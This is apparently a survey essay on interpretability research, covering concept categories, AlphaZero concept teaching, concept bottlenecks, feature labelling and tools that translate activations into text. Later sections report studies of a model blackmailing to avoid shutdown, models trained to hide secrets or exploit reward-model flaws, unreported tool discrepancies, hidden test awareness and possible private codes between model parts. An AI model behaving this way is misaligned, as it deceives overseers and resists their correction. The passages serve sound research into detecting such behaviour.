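Two people can agree about which animals are birds and still disagree about which birds are typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on both questions. They used data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. For each of more than 40 models, they grouped the vectors for the same items with a standard clustering method and compared the clusters with the human categories. Agreement averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

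Agreement within categories was much weaker. If a model's space reflected typicality, the vector for "robin" should be closer than the vector for "penguin" to the vector for "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. This shows that typicality does not determine this closeness. A model could still represent typicality elsewhere, and the test doesn't measure how the model would answer if asked which bird is more typical.

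Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their categories more efficiently than people do. Their score adds the information a category gives about which item someone has in mind to the spread of the items within each category. (Dividing eight items into two equal groups gives one bit of information, and dividing them into four gives two.) Clusters from the models scored better than the human categories. But the spread is a distance between the models' own vectors, and the clustering method is designed to find groups with little spread in that same space. Human categories were almost bound to do worse on this part of the score, so the result is poor evidence that people and models have different aims. The study also had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose vectors are not public.

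### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The studies above measure models against a human standard, and the models fall short. Chess allows the reverse comparison, because AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, is much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

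Schut et al. (2023) define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on to another agent to help it with a task. To find candidates, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a sparse direction in its activations along which the preferred line scored higher than the worse ones at every step.

The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training on a concept's own positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could reconstruct them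 as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could. The second filter selects ideas that are rare in the moves people have played, though people may still have had those ideas.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

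| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move left a weakness that made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four new ones afterwards. Teaching failed for another concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back a pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed its move in a later one.

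The improvement is encouraging but rests on few puzzles. There were four per concept at each stage, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The test on an earlier version of AlphaZero included a comparison with training on random positions, but the test on the grandmasters did not, so they may partly have learned to guess what AlphaZero tends to play. Their comments are better evidence that they grasped specific ideas. One grandmaster explained that the provoked pawn would serve as a "hook" for an attack, which gives a reason for the move and could guide play in other positions.

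### Words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example, without naming the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. If researchers find a neuron that tracks something like sentiment and label it "sentiment", they will tend to assume it matches the human concept. A new word would remind them that it probably doesn't. People can also combine new words with old ones, which they can't do with a direction in activation space by itself. New words also encourage a useful level of detail, since people stop using words that are too specific or too vague.

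One objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express any new concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but reply that long descriptions are hard to combine. For example, we would struggle to form "houseboat" without the word "house". The grandmasters' comments somewhat support the objection, since ordinary chess vocabulary served them well, but they already shared a rich technical language and most users of AI do not. Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues expect machines' concepts to diverge from ours once machines surpass people, and AlphaZero is at least one example of this.

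Their method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word, using pairs of better and worse answers. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. They first taught human concepts to Gemma, a small Google model. When Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7, and even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. A new word for diversity made its guesses much more varied. They then trained a word on the answers that Gemma itself had rated best and worst. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is small, but the training had not included the negated phrase.

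In a larger study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple properties of answers, such as being flattering, short or wrong. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples, but the word for long answers closed only 36%.

The researchers also asked Gemma what the words meant, although it had never seen definitions of them. Another model summarised Gemma's replies as an instruction, and the researchers tested whether this instruction had the same effect as the word. On average, the instruction closed 83% of the gap. For a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, however, the instruction closed 32% of the gap, while the word itself closed 103%.

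Single-word synonyms worked less well, and some were very strange. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

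New words also cause trouble for models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that replacing one word in a sentence with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved the quality of machine translation.

"Lack" works between two models much like a signal in an agreed code, and it reliably produces short answers. But an English speaker who read in a list of labels that the new word means "lack" would expect something to be missing from the answer, and would probably not guess that the answer was just short.

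## Naming concepts for users

Gemma produced "lack" as a name for something it had learned, but the name was of little use to people. Many methods designed for users instead start with a word people already understand and search for a matching state in the model.

### A direction for a chosen word

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) lets users define a concept with examples. Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras. She collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier, or linear probe, on these activations to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector *v* is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary between the sets, pointing towards the striped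 examples.

The next step measures how the output changes along this direction. Let *h*(*a*) be the network's score for "zebra" when the activation is *a*. The gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how quickly the score changes with each component of the activation, so the rate of change along *v* is

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*)·*v*.

The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive:

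TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with *S* > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

For example, if a layer has two components, *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and the gradients for four zebra photographs are (2, 1), (0, 3), (1, −0.5) and (−2, 1), then the values of *S* are 2.0, 2.4, 0.2 and −0.4. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs, so the weak effect of 0.2 counts as much as the strong one of 2.4.

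Any two sets of photographs yield some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This filters out meaningless vectors, but it doesn't check whether a concept's name fits its vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. The vector presumably represented suits, so if moving along it raised the score for some class, the reason could be clothing rather than rank.

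A concept can also affect a network's predictions when TCAV finds no significant link between them. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, TCAV found no such link between medical instruments and the prediction "normal". The researchers then pasted instruments into pictures that had none. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.3% on abnormal pictures and rose from 94.9% to 96.7% on normal ones, as one would expect if instruments make the network more likely to predict "normal". Some pasted instruments may have hidden signs of disease, but that wouldn't explain the improvement on normal pictures.

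Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm for mild cases, although doctors associate that sign with a more severe grade. The network did often grade mild cases too severely. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the sign less importance, but TCAV gives her no way to do this.

### Answers that have to pass through names

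Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, build the named concepts into the network. One part, *g*, turns the input *x* into a list of concept values, and another, *f*, computes the answer from that list:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

For a photograph of a bird, one value might be the probability that its wings are black. Training usually requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers, and penalises errors in both. If a user sees that the model has missed a striped chest, she can set the value for that concept to 1, and *f* will recompute the species.

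The names are informative only if the values carry no information beyond what the names describe. Suppose ravens and crows are equally common, and a unit called "wing colour" gives the probability of black wings as 0.9 for every raven and 0.8 for every crow. Both values fit the name, since both birds have black wings. But *f* can distinguish the species by checking whether the value is above 0.85. A user who sees that a crow's wings are black and raises the value from 0.8 to 1 will change the answer to "raven".

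Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of this leakage. Task leakage occurs when the unit carries more information about the answer *Y* than the true concept does:

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*).

In the example, the unit carries one bit of information about the species, while the true wing colour carries none. In inter-concept leakage, the unit carries extra information about another concept, such as beak shape. On Millikan's theory, what a signal represents depends on how its consumer uses it, so the "wing colour" unit would arguably represent the species too.

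*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by giving each picture the concept labels of another picture, chosen at random, and retraining the model. The labels then carry no information about the answer, so a model that still classifies well must be getting that information some other way. "Label-free" bottlenecks, which don't need people to label the concepts, leaked strongly on this test.

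A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true ones do. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, so its concept values don't explain how it reached the answer.

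Classifiers that explain their answers by pointing to parts of a picture have a similar problem. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested several on photographs of birds, with the network processing each part in isolation. Accuracy fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. Evidence that the explanations had attributed to a wing, for example, had partly come from elsewhere in the picture.

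Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model with no concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless that information gets through some other way. He proposes training models to answer correctly when a user has set all the concepts, so that corrections work despite the leakage. This addresses the raven problem, but a user who only reads the values still can't see part of the reason for the answer. A separate unnamed channel would at least let her see how much of the answer the named concepts don't explain.

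### Bottlenecks in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built bottlenecks for classifying and for generating text. For classification, ChatGPT proposed concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and another model scored how well each concept fitted each text. The resulting classifier was 94.1% accurate on film reviews, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary model.

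Part of that accuracy depends on a correction to the concept scores. If ChatGPT had proposed a concept for one class and a text belonged to another, the researchers set the score to zero. A glowing review that complained about the prices would therefore get zero for "overpriced". This leaks the class label into the concept scores, so the unit could learn something closer to "overpriced, in a bad review". When Sun and colleagues disabled the unit, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive, but only 79% of those reviews clearly described something as overpriced, according to a separate model. Leakage could account for some of the other 21%, as could mistakes by the separate model.

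Generating text requires far more information than a short list of concepts can hold, so the second design has an unnamed layer beside the named units. In an early version trained on encyclopaedia topics, the named units identified a text's topic 99% of the time, but turning up a topic's unit produced text on that topic only 21% of the time, because the model relied mostly on the unnamed layer. Sun and colleagues then trained that layer to make the concepts harder for a linear classifier to detect. This raised the 21% figure to 76%, though the layer may still encode the concepts non-linearly.

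*Concept Layers* (2025) argues that these models are still limited to one task and depend on another language model to supply their concepts. The company Guide Labs has since built a general-purpose model, Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). An automatic system extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. Steerling's score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and unnamed components.

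Steerling's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models trained with widely varying amounts of computation, the bottleneck reduced performance by a small, constant amount, and models trained with more computation relied more on the named concepts. This is good evidence that bottlenecks can work in general language models. The exact sum shows how much a unit contributed to an output, but the unit's name could still be wrong or incomplete.

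### Labels written by a model

Most language models have no named units, and a sparse autoencoder finds features without naming them. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to label a feature. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, find the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and ask another language model to summarise what the passages have in common. The summary becomes the label.

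Researchers can score a label with a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. A language model receives the label and some new text, but not the activations, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. In a simpler version, the model predicts only which passages activate the feature.

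A label can score highly even when it names the wrong concept. Suppose a feature responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers test the label "San Francisco" on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random passages that don't. If 95 of the active passages and one of the random passages mention San Francisco, the label gives the right prediction for 95 active and 99 inactive passages, an accuracy of 97%. If the researchers replace the random passages with 100 that mention San Francisco but not the bridge, the label wrongly predicts activation for all of them, and its accuracy falls to 47.5%. A test can distinguish a concept from its correlates only if it includes passages where one appears without the other.

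Meng and colleagues cite studies that found other faults, including labels that are too broad or fit many features equally well. They propose generating labels from a feature's direction alone. They add the direction to a Gemma model's activations as it processes a fixed prompt, and train the later layers to write the label. Their best version agreed with the existing label for 52% of features in the main test, compared with under 2% before training.

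The method is quick once trained, and some of its labels are more precise than existing ones. For example, one feature was consistently most active on the word "forever". The method labeled it "forever", while the existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states". But Meng and colleagues trained the method on labels that came from strongly activating passages, so it may have learned to reproduce those labels' mistakes. They acknowledge that agreement with other labels of the same kind can't rule this out.

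### Two features for green

Even a label that perfectly predicts when a feature is active may not reveal what the feature does. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes two features that are active when a prompt asks for the colour of grass. Both respond to the word "green" in similar texts, and both directly favour green-related words in the output. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

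The second feature connected mainly to later features for the numerical colour codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A label such as "the colour green" would fit both features, so a user could not tell from it which one to suppress.

The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to affect the answer. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

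| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output words it favours | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The texts that labellers normally use gave scores barely better than guessing. Connections to later features helped, but the best score was still poor. The test used ten groups chosen because their features looked alike, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary labels fail in this way.

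The difference between features for discussing a concept and features for acting on it matters for safety audits. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, which it normally refused to do. When researchers amplified several features related to desperation, only one made the model resort to blackmail. That feature connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. An auditor who chose which feature to monitor by its label could easily have picked one of the others.

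### What people do with the names

Some user studies test only whether people recognise a concept. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five candidates. Someone could do this well without being able to predict the model's answers or notice its mistakes. Researchers sometimes use language models instead of people to test whether explanations help predict a model's answers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language models can make these predictions without using the explanations.

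*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of whether bottlenecks help people make decisions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Each participant classified ten items with one of four kinds of support, and the model was right about eight of the ten.

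| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did significantly better than people without support in both studies, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the model's answer. However, on emails that the model misclassified, people who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

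In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the concept values that were wrong and 5% of those that were right. About a third of the people who could edit never did. Excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy to 86%, just significantly better than accuracy with the answer alone. But this may be because more careful people were more likely to edit. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding non-editors made no such difference for emails. However, email concepts such as "time pressure" are harder to judge, so careful people may have had less to gain from editing them.

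Neither study found that concepts significantly raised overall trust in the model. People who edited agreed less that the system could outperform a novice than those who saw only its answer, perhaps because editing had shown them its mistakes.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found a rise in trust without a clear gain in accuracy. Their 104 participants played Blackjack with advice from one of two models, which were 98.9% and 81.3% accurate in testing. When players edited concepts, such as the total of their cards, they agreed with the model's advice 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% when they made no edits. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust, but players who edited were not significantly more accurate.

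Simply showing the concepts worked better. With the stronger model, accuracy was 91.0% for players who saw concepts they couldn't edit and 84.6% for those who saw no explanation. With the weaker model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The difference was statistically significant with the two models combined, but each group had only about 13 players.

Furby and colleagues also asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions using a bottleneck model. All of them could edit concepts, so there was no comparison group. They made 93 edits, of which only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The edits tended to make the concept values more accurate, but not the model's diagnoses. The participants and the model used the same concept names, but the model apparently weighted the concepts differently in reaching a diagnosis.

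Clinicians often like concept-based explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews six studies of them. In the largest, 46 participants judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. In another, seven radiologists graded prostate scans more accurately with interactive concepts. Two studies of the same task, with ten radiologists each, found little benefit from explanations that highlight parts of an image, but the studies differed in too many ways to compare directly.

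Kim and colleagues tested pixel highlighting on 50 people in 2017, using classifiers that could rely on either a picture or a caption printed in it. Participants saw which pixels had mattered most and judged whether the picture or the caption was more important to the classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV scores identified the more important concept correctly, but participants did not see them, so the experiment does not show whether people would have understood the scores better than the highlighting.

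## Translating activations into text

A label such as "green" describes one feature and stays the same wherever that feature is active. But an activation usually combines many features, and someone investigating a strange answer wants to know what the model's activations contained at a particular point in the text. Several tools translate a whole activation into words. The oldest returns a list of likely next words, while the newest writes several short paragraphs.

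### Stopping the model early

The logit lens, which a researcher using the name nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It takes the unembedding matrix *U*, which normally turns the last layer's vector into token scores, and applies it to the vector *h* from a middle layer:

*p* = softmax(*U* norm(*h*)),

where norm is the rescaling that the model performs before its final step. The result is a probability for each token, as if the model had to choose its next word at that layer.

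This can work because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a middle vector may already point partly towards the eventual answer. Suppose vectors have two components and the rows of *U* for "Austin", "Sacramento" and "rabbit" are (1, 2), (2, −1) and (0, −1). If the rescaled middle vector is (0.5, 1), the scores are 2.5, 0 and −1, and "Austin" gets a probability of 90%.

Earlier layers may also store information along directions that the final matrix does not decode correctly. Later versions, such as the Jacobian lens that Anthropic introduced in 2026, are designed to correct for this. The Jacobian lens uses a linear map for each layer, computed by averaging the effects of small changes to activations at many positions. But any such lens returns only a list of tokens, so Chalmers's complaint about lists of concepts applies to it too.

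### Questions about an activation

Language models can write whole sentences, so researchers tried having them describe activations. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert an activation into a model while it processes a different prompt, either in place of a word's vector or at a middle layer. The model then describes the activation without extra training. But training helps a great deal. Pan and colleagues soon fine-tuned a model to answer questions about activations.

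Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks. An Activation Oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation *v* to the oracle's own vector *h* at the placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖.

This gives the added vector the same length as *h*, so activations from different layers have comparable influence.

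The roughly one million training examples came from three tasks. In the first, the oracle received activations from a conversation and answered questions about the assistant's instructions, such as whether the assistant had to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, it received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicted up to 20 tokens before or after them. This last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

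Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models played a game of giving hints about a word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that followed coded instructions and concealed them, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method 52%. Methods that use no activations also did well. The best of them had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". It beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

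An oracle might succeed just by recovering the text that produced the activation. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. When asked about facts such as the person's favourite food, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore extracted some information that was not in the prompt, but the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

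Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often guess, and they can base their guesses on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10%. When asked about a reply on electronic locks, one of these oracles made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

### A round trip through words

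A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool used to obtain the figures on test awareness, describes an activation without being given a question about it. Its two parts, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one word's vector in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

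If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error

*L* = E‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. They report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

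The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it picks each word at random according to its probabilities, and a derivative can't pass through that choice. For the NLAs of open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

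At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

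The warm start affects what we can conclude from a description. The verbalizer first learned to write what Claude imagined a model might be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of those summaries persisted through all later training. Nobody knows what the unexplained 20 to 40% of the variance contains, and even a small part of an activation can have a large effect on behaviour.

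### Readable text or a private code

The reconstruction loss doesn't require the text to be readable. Like the sender and receiver that learned to communicate about random noise, the verbalizer and reconstructor could settle on a code that no one else understands. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers use the warm start and a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty discourages the verbalizer from changing its word choices too much to improve the reconstruction.

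Readable text could still contain a hidden code, for example in the order of its points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore altered descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow over training. This is good evidence against a code in the exact wording or order, but it doesn't rule out one in the choice of topics, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topics.

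Shortening the description to two or three sentences also reduced the FVE substantially, as did removing contradictory claims to make it coherent. The researchers point out that both changes remove information, so the drop is not clear evidence of a code. But contradictory claims can't all be literally true, so if they help to rebuild an activation, some must work more like hints about a general area of meaning.

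The descriptions became more informative as training continued. The researchers devised five tests in which they could predict some of what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it. Scores improved for all three Claude models they tested, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so it already had most of its ability on that test after the warm start. A model that could read the original text would do well on all five tests, so the tests are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs find anything a reader of the text would miss.

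### From rabbit to mouse

When Claude Opus 4.6 has to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it often ends the second line with "rabbit". Descriptions of the activation at the end of the first line already mention a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited such a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original result from the edited one to get a direction Δ. They then changed the model's activation at that position to

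*h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change.

With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description changed nothing in Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the model's rhyme plan, so the choice of layer seems to matter a lot.

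Adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the developer's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited descriptions to present even numbers as penalised and changed a single activation accordingly. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. Since the edit only replaced talk of reward with talk of penalty, it seems to have changed something the model uses to choose its answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

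### Checking descriptions against other evidence

The replies in Russian provide a more practical test. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the English message mentioned vodka, but descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each with a switch to a different language, descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before it began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The strongest support came from outside the tool, when the researchers found the mismatched training data that the descriptions had led them to suspect.

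In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a program to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the program to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before running the program, and a diagram of influences between features, like the one for Dallas and Austin, supported this. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The timing is evidence against a plan, although they can't rule out one that was present at a layer the NLA didn't read.

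Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help uncover a model's hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. It had learned about these flaws from invented documents about a fictional study. An automated investigator without access to the training data identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

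This NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its parameters already contained information about the fictional study. An activation might have carried only a faint cue, and the verbalizer might have filled in the rest from its parameters. This possibility may not matter to an investigator looking for the motive, but it weakens the claim that the activation itself represented everything in the description. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer included individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea of exploiting reward models.

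### Suspicions the model did not write down

To measure unspoken awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model then judged whether each description showed awareness of a test. For example, "this is a safety evaluation context" counted, but a mention of evaluating sources carefully did not. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97% of them.

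A transcript counted as aware if any of its 50 descriptions did. This rule makes the percentages sensitive to rare errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The actual rate in ordinary conversations was below 1%, so errors there must be rarer than one in a thousand. Of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's own staff, two (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

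The researchers checked the measure with three comparisons in which awareness should change in a predictable direction. They first compared tests with real use. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, including destructive coding (16%) and SWE-bench Verified (26%). On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

They next took the difference between activations for a prompt that said the model was being tested and activations for a matched prompt that did not, then added this vector or its opposite to the model's activations at every layer. On all six tests they sampled, adding the vector raised measured awareness and adding its opposite lowered it. This confirms that the verbalizer responds to the vector, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model represents a situation as a test when no one intervenes, since the vector came from a prompt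 about testing.

The last comparison used more realistic versions of 11 tests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower in every case, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Together, the comparisons make it likely that NLAs detect something related to whether the model is in a test. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and recommend using the rates only for comparisons. Some descriptions counted toward the rate because they named a benchmark's format, and a model could recognise the format of SWE-bench without concluding that it is being tested.

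The method also misses cases of test awareness. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. The 50 tokens came from responses of several thousand tokens, so they could easily miss the relevant passage. But even descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it.

Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test would be easier, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model could then reread the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it had not reached before, and that a deceptive model might lie. They think a verbalizer is less likely to do either, because it sees only one activation and training rewards it for describing that activation fully.

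### Which claims to believe

NLAs often invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from NLA descriptions and compare them with the original texts. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims were usually still related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

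True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in descriptions of nearby tokens, and deleting them usually harmed the reconstruction more. The effect of deletion is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so longer training may not reduce it.

The researchers therefore trust repeated themes more than single details and check important findings by other methods. This is sensible, but they could establish these patterns only for claims about the text. They have to assume that the same patterns hold for claims about what the model suspects or intends, which can't be checked against an original.

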